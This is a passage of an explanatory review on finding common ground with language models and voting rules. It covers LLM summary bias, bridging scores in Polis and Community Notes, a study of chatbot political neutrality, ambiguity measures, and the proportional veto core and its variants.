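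Cunningham and colleagues applied it to five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The summaries tended to represent speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, often left these speakers out altogether, while GPT-5 showed the least positional bias. The summaries were also less faithful to people who spoke languages other than English, and more faithful to left-of-centre parties. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports no effect of order in lists of up to 1,000 opinions. Short opinions on one question often repeat each other, so a model that misses one may still pick up a similar one elsewhere in the list.

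Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the order bias. It helped to have the models summarise each speech separately, combine the summaries by theme, and then write the final text.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the steps further. They used a language model to extract each critic's verdict on the plot, the script and so on from film reviews. An algorithm then found the combined verdict with the smallest total distance from the critics' verdicts, and a language model put it into words. GPT-5 could summarise conflicting reviews reasonably well without the algorithm, but weaker models often could not. With the algorithm, results varied much less between models. The algorithm doesn't by itself protect a minority, because if the distances are simply added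 up, the combined verdict on the plot is whatever most critics thought of it.

Larger models are not reliably fairer either. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on news stories covered by left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, and medium-sized models often produced fairer summaries than the largest ones. The models under-represented centrist views, so the neglected views are not always the most radical. These findings may not apply to citizens' opinions, which differ from news articles. None of the models in these comparisons is newer than 2025, so current ones may omit less.

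### Being mentioned and being willing to sign

A statement can mention a minority's view and still reject it. In the earlier five-voter example, "Some of us want lower limits on all roads, but the group supports the present ones" includes the two dissenters' view and might well score high on coverage, but they would have little reason to sign it. They might accept Statement M, which lowers the limits near schools, as a step in the right direction, even though it omits their demand for lower limits on all roads.

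The Habermas Machine experiments come closest to linking the presence of minority opinions in a statement with acceptance of it, because the revised statements gave the minority more weight and participants preferred them. But that preference, between 64 and 68 per cent, is an average over all participants. Where the minority is 29 per cent of a group, the majority could produce such a figure without any votes from dissenters. This probably didn't happen, since the dissenters had the most to gain from a revision, but confirming that would require separate figures for the minority.

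How far a statement leans towards the majority also seems to be a poor predictor of whether people change their minds. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority.

If minorities could block statements, as Chooi and colleagues propose, the two dissenters' preferences would count whether or not the text mentioned their views.

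## Approval from opposing groups, and the suspicion of vagueness

A bridging score also gives dissenters some influence. It is high only if every opposing group approves of the statement, so enthusiasm in a large group can't make up for rejection in a small one. Suppose 80 drivers and 20 cyclists vote on three statements about speed limits:

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Cyclists who agree | Everyone who agrees | Lower of the two rates | Product of the two rates |
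|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every limit | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Lower limits near schools | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Enforce the present limits | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Keeping every limit has higher overall approval (76 per cent) than lowering the limits near schools (64 per cent). But if each option is scored by its approval rate in whichever of the two groups approves of it less, lowering the limits near schools scores higher, at 60 per cent to 20 per cent.

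Polis, the platform where participants vote on each other's statements, first clusters people who vote alike. It then scores each statement by what its makers call group-informed consensus. When there are two groups, this score is the product of their agreement rates, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. The product and the minimum can rank statements differently. In the table, enforcing the present limits has the highest product, although half the cyclists don't agree with it. On real Polis data, the two scores track each other closely.

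Both scores are unreliable when few members of a group have voted. The ambiguity paper therefore adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each group's count, so two agreements out of two votes give a rate of 0.75.

### A score without separate groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), does not sort people into groups at all. Users write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the underlying model, which predicts the rating that person $u$ gives to note $n$:

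$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The term $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how much more generous this rater is than average. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to be published. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses this threshold, though X has since added other checks.

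Suppose two raters of ordinary generosity are at opposite ends of the line, with $f_u=1$ and $f_u=-1$, and $\mu=0.5$. If both find a note helpful, the model predicts their ratings exactly by giving the note a score of 0.5 and a factor of 0. If only the first does, the exact fit is a score of 0 and a factor of 0.5. One-sided approval therefore affects the note's factor and adds nothing to its score.

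If only the first rater has seen the note, either explanation fits. The fitting procedure penalises large values, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times heavier for scores than for factors, so the exact fit with the smallest penalty puts about 0.42 into the factor and only 0.08 into the score. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. This makes it harder for chance or a few coordinated supporters to get a note published, but it is also the main obstacle to publishing good notes.

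As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the model learns the viewpoints that best account for differences in the votes, so nobody has to decide in advance who counts as liberal or conservative.

Twitter's earlier rule required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the factor model did better than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, who liked the notes less. But in a later survey, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the notes the model chose helpful, so agreement between raters with different viewpoints did not produce equal approval among the public.

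### Balanced approval of AI answers

Stray and colleagues, whose study of chatbot answers produced the PARETO dataset, asked people directly which side they were on. They define a politically neutral answer as one with maximum equal approval. Such an answer must be on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the answers on the frontier, it is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The first condition is necessary because an answer that both sides detest would also have a small gap.

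The study covered 20 American controversies about values, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, the researchers used a standard survey question to sort participants into two sides. They also collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models answered every prompt in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt, one arguing for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and did not conclude in favour of either. This gave 1,600 answers. Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and responded to seven statements about it, for a total of 208,152 evaluations.

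The scores below are average responses to "I approve of this AI response", where 0 is "strongly disagree", 0.5 is neutral and 1 is "strongly agree". The last column is the less satisfied side's score on each issue, averaged over the issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Less satisfied side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
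| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives by default. Grok leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. These leanings cancel out in the averages, so Grok looks the most even, but it has the lowest figure of the five in the last column.

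On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best reached 0.70. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, but 0.60 is closer to neutral than to "agree" (0.75). The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Only GPT 5.4 wrote balanced answers, so the study can't show which model is best at writing them on request.

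Approval fell by less than 10 per cent on average when people got a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side. The drop was larger for conservatives on abortion, at 26 per cent, and for liberals on cutting police budgets, at 14 per cent. The researchers attributed this to people who object to any presentation of the other side. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

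### Who counts as a group

All these measures depend on how a person or an algorithm has divided people into groups, and they don't protect a minority within a group unless it has been recognised as a group itself. Suppose that 16 of the 80 drivers deliver goods for a living and all reject a statement that the other 64 drivers and 16 of the 20 cyclists accept. Drivers and cyclists both have an agreement rate of 0.8, so the bridging score is high. If the delivery drivers are counted as a third group, the score falls to 0, even though everyone's views are the same.

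Stray and colleagues reduce the problem by defining the sides separately for each issue. Their data support this choice, because most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Views on trade unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right division. But a side's average can still hide disagreement within it. If four fifths of a side choose "agree" and one fifth choose "disagree", the answer's average score from that side is 0.65, about as high as any default answer scored with conservatives.

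For future work they suggest a form of clustering that guarantees representation to every like-minded group above a certain size. With four sides, for instance, the threshold would be a quarter of the population. This would help large overlooked groups, though not the delivery drivers, who are 16 per cent of the voters. (The proportional veto core avoids the choice of groups by giving a guarantee to every possible coalition.)

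In Community Notes, the corresponding choice is the number of lines on which the model places people. Wojcik and colleagues used one because a second added little on their small dataset, and X still uses one. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one line is too few. On a slightly later set of ratings, one line reduced the typical error in predicting unseen ratings from 0.377 to 0.309. A second reduced it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference.

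The researchers interpret the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second. The label for the second dimension is a guess, but the dimension seems to reflect a real difference between people. When the researchers estimated raters' positions only from other topics, it still helped predict how those raters judged notes on COVID and Ukraine.

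X's decisions also follow this second division. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divide left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. The unrecognised group still has some influence here, because its low ratings lower the note's score. But a model with one line can't distinguish a note that some people value and others reject from one that everybody finds mediocre.

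Adding the second line to the model would not by itself get these notes published, because their scores stay low. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open what the rule should be. Requiring agreement across both divisions would be stricter than the present system, and requiring it across either one would be more permissive.

### Do vague statements win more approval?

A statement might also appeal to opposing groups because it is so vague that nobody can object. Drivers and cyclists would probably both approve of "Speed limits should be sensible and fair." Critics of Polis similarly suspect that some of its consensus is illusory. Low and colleagues' evidence that specific statements lose support came only from language models acting as judges. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tests the suspicion against people's actual votes and ratings.

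The paper treats a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what follows from it. Each rater considers a set of concrete cases and answers two questions about each: does the statement permit this, and does it prohibit this? The two answers combine into one number, which is 1 if the rater thinks the statement permits the case, 0 if they think it prohibits it, and 0.5 if they think it does neither. With $\bar x_j$ as the average over all raters for case $j$, and $m$ cases, the ambiguity score, called DELTA, is

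$$\mathrm{DELTA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}4\,\bar x_j(1-\bar x_j)$$

If all 30 raters think that a statement permits a case, the case contributes 0. If 27 think so and 3 think the opposite, it contributes 0.36, and an even split contributes 1. A case also contributes 1 if every rater answers 0.5. The score therefore counts a platitude as ambiguous even if everyone agrees that it settles nothing.

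Because each statement needs hundreds of judgements, the researchers mostly used simulated raters. GPT-5 invented the cases and 30 people with opposing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as each of them. To check the simulated raters against real ones, the researchers had 30 Americans judge each of 20 university speech policies. The simulated scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, and matched them far better than a language model's direct ratings of how ambiguous each policy was.

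They then scored statements from four Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about Austrian climate policy (consumption, housing and energy). If vagueness helped to bridge divisions, more ambiguous statements should have had higher bridging scores. In the main analysis, ambiguity and bridging scores were not significantly related in any of the four conversations. When the researchers varied the minimum number of votes a statement needed for inclusion, the energy conversation showed a weak negative rank correlation, between −0.14 and −0.30 over much of the range. No conversation showed a stable positive correlation.

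The researchers also examined the Habermas Machine's statements from the virtual citizens' assembly, using only the groups that had members on both sides at the start. Participants were less likely to "strongly agree" with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to "slightly agree" or stay neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

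There are reasons for caution. If the simulated scores are no more accurate here than on the speech policies, a true correlation of 0.4 with bridging would appear as only about 0.2. That would be hard to detect in any one of the four conversations, which had 63 to 133 usable statements each, though it should probably have shown up in at least one. The Polis statements were also machine translations, and the simulated raters could be odd choices. For example, a simulated 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan rated British statements about prisons.

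A more serious limitation is that the people who wrote the Polis statements were mostly giving their own opinions. The results make it unlikely that vague statements generally bridge better, but a writer trying to maximise approval may still turn to vagueness. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) gave 44 American students that aim. The students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers, with a $50 bonus for the proposals that won the most support, as predicted by GPT-4.1 from interviews with 90 people. The control group saw only how predicted support was distributed, which resembles a bridging system with no explanations. The other students could also hear interviewees explain their views in their own voices.

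Ravi and colleagues scored the drafts separately for quality, with this formula:

$$Q=V\cdot\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{3}+\frac{J}{2}+P\right)$$

$V$ is 0 for irrelevant or adversarial submissions and 1 for the rest. $S$ measures specificity from 0 (no clear stance) to 3 (several connected details), $J$ measures justification from 0 to 2, and $P$ is 1 if the text acknowledges other perspectives. Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring, after its scores on 12 drafts closely matched those of two human coders.

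Both groups raised predicted support from about 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent, but average quality was 0.46 for students who heard the interviewees and 0.35 for the others. This suggests that similar gains in support can accompany different levels of quality, although the difference in quality just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The result is also poor evidence about vagueness in particular, because specificity was almost the same in the two groups (1.68 and 1.57) and about four fifths of the quality gap came from acknowledging other perspectives.

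In interviews after the task, a student in the control group described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to gain support. A student who had heard the interviewees concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". These students were learning what GPT-4.1 predicted, and real voters might have reacted differently. One complained that adding a subsidy for small businesses made no difference to the prediction. If such details don't change the prediction, writers have little reason to include them.

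The danger of vagueness may therefore be greatest for systems that choose statements by predicted approval, as the Habermas Machine does in its first stage. Ravi and colleagues suggest showing writers a quality score next to the predicted support. Organisers could also ask people who approved a statement what it implies for a few concrete cases, which would show whether they had understood it the same way.

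## The proportional veto core

The proportional veto core gives every possible group of voters some power to rule statements out, so nobody has to sort the voters into groups first. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced it in papers from 1981 and 1982, for ordinary votes on a fixed list of alternatives. His principle is that a group with a share x of the voters may rule out a share x of the alternatives. The core consists of the alternatives that no group can rule out.

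### When a group can block a statement

Suppose that n voters have ranked m statements. A coalition here is any set of voters, whether or not they know each other. Coalition T blocks statement a if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to a, and S is large enough:

$$\frac{|S|}{m}>1-\frac{|T|}{n}$$

Here |S| is the number of statements in S and |T| the number of voters in T. A coalition of 30 per cent of the voters can therefore block a statement a if its members all prefer the same set of statements to a, and that set makes up more than 70 per cent of the list. Such a coalition could veto everything outside S, which would guarantee a result that all its members prefer to a.

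Because the inequality is strict, a coalition's veto power is slightly less than its share. The number of statements it can veto is m|T|/n, rounded up, minus 1. With five voters and four statements, one voter can veto nothing, two can veto one statement, three can veto two, and four can veto three.

In the earlier example, three voters rank the statements in the order A, M, B, Z, and two rank them in the order B, M, Z, A. The table lists the coalitions that matter.

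| Statement | Coalition | Statements it prefers | Their share of the list | Share it must exceed | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (keep every limit) | The two | B, M, Z | 0.75 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B (lower limits on all roads) | The three | A, M | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Z (halve every limit) | All five | M, B | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| M (lower limits near schools) | The three | A | 0.25 | 0.4 | No |
| M (lower limits near schools) | The two | B | 0.25 | 0.6 | No |

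Only M remains in the core. Borda's choice of M depended on Z being on the list, but removing Z doesn't change the core. The two voters still block A because they prefer two of the three remaining statements to it (0.67, above the threshold of 0.6). The three voters still block B, leaving only M.

Moulin proved that the core is never empty. He also proved that it is as small as possible, in that any other scheme that gives coalitions of equal size equal power and always leaves at least one alternative unblocked has a core that includes this one (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020, *Computing the proportional veto core*). If an organiser gave every group more vetoes than its share, every statement would sometimes be blocked.

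### Vote by veto

In 1978, before the core was defined, the economist Dennis Mueller proposed the procedure behind it. Each voter submits one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns, each striking out the remaining alternative they like least. With n voters and n + 1 alternatives, exactly one alternative is left.

No coalition can block that winner, as Chooi and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose that k voters all prefer every statement in S to the winner. The winner was on the list throughout, so each of these voters struck out a statement they liked less than the winner. The k statements they struck and the winner itself therefore all lie outside S, so S contains at most m − k − 1 statements, which is fewer than the coalition would need to block the winner.

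Mueller's procedure works only when there is exactly one more alternative than voters. Moulin removed this restriction by replacing each voter and each alternative with several identical copies. But the result can still depend on who goes first. Suppose Ann ranks three statements M, A, Z and Ben ranks them A, M, Z. If Ann goes first, she vetoes Z, Ben vetoes M, and A wins. If Ben goes first, M wins. Both results are in the core, but whoever goes first is at a disadvantage, because they use their only veto on the statement both rank last.

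Ianovski and Kondratev's solution is to have everyone veto at the same time. In their rule, Veto by Consumption (VBC), each statement starts with one unit of capacity, and each voter consumes their least favourite remaining statement at a rate of one unit per unit of time. When a statement is used up, the voters who were consuming it move on to their least favourite of those that remain. The last statement to be used up wins.

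In the five-voter example, three voters start on Z and two start on A. Z is gone at time 1/3, and the three move on to B. A is gone at time 1/2. The two voters would turn to Z next, but it is already gone, so they start on M. B is gone at 2/3. M is eaten last, at 4/5, so it wins.

The proof that VBC always picks from the core is much like the one for vote by veto. As long as the winner remains, members of a blocking coalition T eat only statements outside S. The whole run lasts m/n units of time, so they eat |T| × m/n units. If T could block the winner, the statements outside S would total less than that, so the winner would have been eaten before the end.

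VBC treats all voters alike, but it can produce ties. For Ann and Ben, it declares A and M joint winners. Ties become rare as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. When Ianovski and Kondratev generated random rankings, VBC selected an average of 1.58 winners with four voters and four candidates, and 1.04 with ten of each.

### Is an unblocked statement common ground?

Chooi and colleagues argue that the core is the right definition of common ground. They want every deliberation to guarantee that a minority can avoid the statements it most disagrees with. This guarantee should hold for cohesive coalitions of all sizes, which a majoritarian rule such as Schulze cannot ensure.

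The emphasis on avoiding bad statements makes sense for a text that speaks for everyone. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, compare a buffet with a code of conduct. Guests at a buffet can ignore the dishes they dislike, so it is enough that everyone finds something to eat. But members of a university department must follow all ten guidelines on supervising PhD students, including any they object to. A joint statement is more like the guidelines. Aziz and colleagues add that in a polarised group, giving each side some of its favourite points could produce a statement that contradicts itself.

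But a statement in the core can still be one that nobody approves of. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four candidates. The first voter approves of b and c, the second of b and d, and the third of c and d. Their full rankings could be b, c, a, d; b, d, a, c; and c, d, a, b, respectively. Each voter can then veto their last choice, which removes d, c and b. Only a is left in the core, and nobody approves of it, although two of the three voters approve of each of the other candidates.

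Halpern and colleagues built these rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily, but people could hold them sincerely. A statement can be the only member of the core even if nobody is willing to sign it, which seems to me the most serious problem with using the core to define common ground. The core is better understood as a test that a statement of common ground should pass, and organisers would still have to ask people whether they accept the result.

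The guarantee for coalitions of every size is weaker when the list of statements is short, and this most affects small minorities, whom the majority can most easily ignore. A group can veto the statement it ranks last only if its share of the voters exceeds 1/m, where m is the number of statements. The delivery drivers from the earlier example, who were 16 per cent of the voters, would need a list of at least seven statements to veto one. In the Habermas Machine's votes, where five people rank four statements, a lone dissenter has no veto. If the other four all put the same statement first, it is the only one in the core, even if the dissenter ranks it last. If the five people ranked 16 statements, as many as there were candidates in the simulated election, the dissenter could veto three.

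Schulze can choose an alternative outside the core, but so can many other rules. The majority criterion requires an alternative to win if more than half the voters rank it first. In the five-voter example, that alternative is A, which is not in the core. So no rule that satisfies the majority criterion can always choose from the core, and this includes plurality and instant runoff as well as Schulze.

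Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) quantify this conflict in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*. For each rule, they calculate the smallest share of voters that can guarantee victory to one of their shared favourites, and the smallest share that can block the candidates they all rank at the bottom. In general, rules that make it easy for a majority to win also make it easy to veto. Instant runoff gives groups the most power on both measures, but those groups are majorities. The proportional veto core, Borda and Black's rule (which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise) are exceptions that combine strong veto power with relatively weak majority power. Borda and Black's rule can still choose candidates outside the core. Black's rule elects A in the five-voter example, and Borda does so once Z is removed.

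Whether a rule should override a majority depends on what the group is choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who rank three options a, b, c and 40 who rank them b, c, a. The core contains only b. If the options are presidential candidates, they see a good case for a, since 60 per cent of the public would constantly oppose b. If the options are meeting times, choosing a instead of b leaves the hall half empty rather than full. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, a probably won't stop the violence. A statement made in the name of the whole group is more like the peace terms than the presidency.

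### What the core leaves out

Like the other rules based on rankings, the core ignores how strongly people feel. The two voters who rank A last can block it even if they like it only slightly less than the other options.

Chooi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to statements that people value more. A group can then block a statement only if S contains a large enough share of the total weight, which makes popular statements harder to block. In the five-voter example, the two dissenters can block A only while A has less than 40 per cent of the weight. Above that, A is the only statement in the core. The suggestion makes sense, but it requires the organiser to measure how much people value each statement, which using rankings was meant to avoid.

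The core also depends heavily on which other statements are on the list. Suppose the language model writes a second version of A, which every voter ranks directly below the original. The two dissenters now prefer three of the five statements to A, exactly 0.6, which isn't enough to block it, so A joins M in the core. With a third version, the three supporters of A prefer half the list to M, which is enough to block M and leave A as the only member. Anyone who can add near-copies to the list can therefore change which groups have an effective veto. This is a drawback of letting a statement's frequency count, as Chooi and colleagues want.

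To block a statement, a coalition must also agree on which statements it prefers. If one voter ranks three statements a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, each can veto their last choice, which leaves b, the natural compromise. Halpern and colleagues consider a stronger version of the core, in which each member of a coalition must prefer enough statements to the one they oppose, but those statements can differ between members. Under this version the two voters can together block b as well, because each prefers another statement to it, so no statement remains in the core. Requiring agreement on S prevents the two extremes from jointly blocking a compromise, but it also means that a large group whose members all dislike a statement for different reasons may be unable to block it.

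The core may also contain too many statements to be of much help. With random rankings, five voters and four candidates, Ianovski and Kondratev found that it contained 47 per cent of the candidates on average. With many voters and few candidates, the expected share is half. Small changes in these numbers can greatly change the share. With 100 voters, the average was 73 per cent for 100 candidates but 37 per cent for 101, because each voter can then veto a candidate alone. These figures may overstate the problem, since real opinions are less scattered than random rankings and voters who agree can block more. When the core is still too large, Chooi and colleagues propose choosing the statement in it with the highest Borda score. VBC also usually reduces the core to one winner.

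### Strategic vetoes

All of this assumes that people rank the statements honestly. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that honesty may not be an equilibrium under vote by veto, so a voter can sometimes gain by vetoing a statement other than their least favourite.

Ann is in this position if she goes first. She likes M best, but if she honestly vetoes Z, Ben strikes out M and A wins. If she strikes out A instead, Ben strikes out Z and Ann gets her favourite. Ianovski and Kondratev add that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to elect the same alternative as honest ones. That expectation fails with this order of vetoes, because sophisticated voters elect M instead of A, though M is still in the core.

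The risk is greater when voters veto simultaneously. Under VBC, Ann can turn a tie between A and M into a win for M by falsely ranking A last. If Ben does the same to M, they eliminate both A and M, and the winner is Z, which both of them like least.

Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, designed a class of voting procedures to prevent such failures of coordination. All voters submit their lists of vetoes at once, and a lottery picks the winner from the options nobody has vetoed. Every equilibrium of these procedures is coalition-proof, meaning that no voter or group of voters can benefit from a credible departure from it. The drawback is the lottery, which may be hard to defend to people who have just spent an hour discussing what the statement should say.

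No voting rule is likely to prevent strategic voting entirely. Ianovski and Kondratev cite a theorem about rules that may declare several winners, where optimists judge a set of winners by its best member and pessimists by its worst. If neither can ever gain by lying, and every alternative can win on its own, the rule must be a dictatorship. They also found a fast way to determine whether a pessimist can manipulate the core. But a manipulator needs to know how everyone else will vote, which is unlikely in a private deliberation among strangers. If a reward model predicts the rankings, participants can't veto anything directly and would have to misstate their opinions to manipulate the result.

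### Close variants

Several recent papers each change the core to meet one of these objections. Halpern and colleagues replace rankings with approval ballots, on which voters mark the statements they accept. Their guarantee depends on how flexible the voters are, meaning the share of statements they approve of. If every member of a group approves of at least a share s of the statements, and the group makes up more than 1 − s of the voters, at least one member must approve of the winner.

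No rule can guarantee more than this, and they found a scoring rule that achieves it for every s at once. Ordinary approval voting gives the guarantee only to larger groups, those with more than 1/(1+s) of the voters. If each member approves of half the statements, the group must exceed two thirds of the voters instead of one half. In the example with three voters, the guarantee rules out candidate a, which nobody accepts. Approval ballots seem better suited to common ground than rankings because they record acceptance. But the guarantee is modest, since one satisfied group member is enough to meet it, however many others object.

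Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, seek to balance the power of majorities and minorities. Each voter gives one point to each of their k favourite candidates and then casts k vetoes, one at a time. Each veto takes a point from that voter's lowest-ranked remaining candidate. A candidate with no points left drops out when the next veto reaches it. When k equals the number of candidates, the possible winners are exactly the members of the proportional veto core. When k is 1, the majority has much more power. In the five-voter example, k = 1 elects A and any higher value elects M.

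Protecting minorities more strongly can make the result worse for voters overall. Kizilkaya and Kempe measure this with metric distortion, which treats voters and candidates as points in a space where people prefer candidates closer to them. The distortion is the largest possible ratio between the voters' total distance from the winner and their total distance from the best candidate. It is 3 for k = 1, the lowest any rule can guarantee without a lottery. For the proportional veto core with m candidates, it is 2m − 1, or 31 with 16 statements. These are worst cases, and typical results may be far better.

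If only the distance of the voter furthest from the winner counts, the distortion is at most 3 for every value of k. On this measure of how badly off anyone can be, the core offers no better guarantee than the rule that favours majorities. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this discrepancy unresolved. They also concede that their measure of minority protection requires a minority to agree perfectly on which candidates belong at the bottom, which real minorities rarely do.

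*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the veto core from a single winner to a complete ranking of the candidates. A coalition's objection now limits how high a candidate, or a set of candidates, may appear. Reversing all the rankings turns the version for sets into a rule about representation, which guarantees seats to groups whose members nearly agree on their favourites. Each outside candidate that some member ranks above one of these favourites reduces the group's guarantee by at most one seat, and a smaller reduction is not always possible.

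Aziz and colleagues instead extend the core to choosing several items, such as the separate points of a joint statement. Suppose a group must choose two points out of five, and a majority ranks two of them above two others. The majority can then insist on leaving out at least one of the two it ranks lower. This lets a coalition object to part of a statement without rejecting all of it, which is closer to how people negotiate a text. Checking whether a selection meets this standard is computationally hard in general, whereas Ianovski and Kondratev's method can check a single statement quickly, even with many voters.

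## Measuring how far a statement is from the core

Moulin's core requires a finite list of statements, because a coalition's power depends on the share of the list that its members prefer. A language model can keep writing new statements indefinitely, so there is no finite list. The core also sorts statements only into blocked and unblocked, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a statement almost everyone would reject. Chooi and colleagues solve both problems by assigning weights to statements instead of counting them, and by adding some slack to the condition for blocking.

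### From counting to weighing

The weights come from a probability distribution over statements, called D, which is easiest to think of as a language model with a fixed prompt. The weight of a set of statements S, written μ_D(S), is the chance that the model's next statement is in S. If 30 of every 100 statements propose lower limits near schools, all the versions of that proposal have a combined weight of 0.3.

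Coalition T ε-blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

$$\mu_D(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0 and D gives every statement on a finite list the same weight, this is Moulin's condition. A larger ε makes blocking harder. The ε-proportional veto core, or ε-PVC, consists of the statements that no coalition can ε-block. The critical ε of a statement is the smallest non-negative ε at which the statement belongs to the ε-PVC. A lower critical ε means better common ground.

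The critical ε is the largest value, across all coalitions, of a coalition's share of the voters plus the weight of everything its members all prefer to the statement, minus 1. It can't be negative, because the coalition of all voters has a share of 1 and so gives at least 0.

In the five-voter example, where three people rank the statements A, M, B, Z and two rank them B, M, Z, A, a weight of 0.25 for each statement gives these results:

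| Statement | Coalition with the strongest objection | Its share of the voters | Weight of what it prefers | Critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | None | – | – | 0 |
| B | The three | 0.6 | 0.5 (A, M) | 0.10 |
| A | The two | 0.4 | 0.75 (B, M, Z) | 0.15 |
| Z | All five | 1 | 0.5 (M, B) | 0.50 |

An equivalent definition of the core by Micha and Kizilkaya makes A's critical ε of 0.15 easier to interpret. For a given coalition, the definition uses the set containing the statement in question and everything that at least one member ranks below it. The coalition blocks the statement if this set's share of the list is smaller than the coalition's share of the voters. The two dissenters are 40 per cent of the voters and their set contains only A, which is 25 per cent of the list, so the critical ε is the difference between the two shares.

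Chooi and colleagues describe a statement's distance from the core as the smallest fraction of voters that one must ignore in each coalition so that no coalition can veto the statement. With 100 voters who have the same two rankings in the same proportions, the 40 who put A last could still veto it if we ignored 14 of them, but not if we ignored 15.

B does better than A, although three of the five voters prefer A to B. Those three rank only half the list above B, while the other two rank A last.

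The critical ε doesn't show what is wrong with a statement. A's 0.15 reflects a minority that the statement ignores, while Z's 0.50 reflects the preference of all five voters for M and B. Anyone who reports a high critical ε should therefore also report which coalition caused it.

A small group can't raise the critical ε much. The weight of S is at most 1, so no coalition can raise the critical ε above its own share of the voters. The delivery drivers in the earlier example are 16 per cent of the voters, so they could raise it to 0.16 at most, however much they disliked the statement. Even when the critical ε is only 0.01, one person in a hundred may think the statement is worse than anything else the model might write.

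### Why some slack is necessary

A finite list always has at least one unblocked statement, but when there are infinitely many statements, there may be none. Chooi and colleagues prove the infinite case with statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where statement i has weight 1/2^i and every voter prefers higher numbers. All the voters then prefer statement i+1 to statement i. Statement i+1 has positive weight, which is all a unanimous coalition needs to block statement i when ε is 0, so the 0-PVC is empty.

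In this example, the statements numbered above i have a total weight of 1/2^i, which is therefore the critical ε of statement i. It is 0.5 for the first statement, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. The values get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it, so there is no best statement.

Any positive slack solves the problem, because Chooi and colleagues prove that the ε-PVC always has a weight of at least ε. The proof uses a version of vote by veto in which each voter strikes out a total weight of (1 − ε)/n instead of one statement. If a statement weighs more than that, a voter can strike out part of its weight. After all n turns, the voters have struck out a weight of 1 − ε, so a weight of ε remains.

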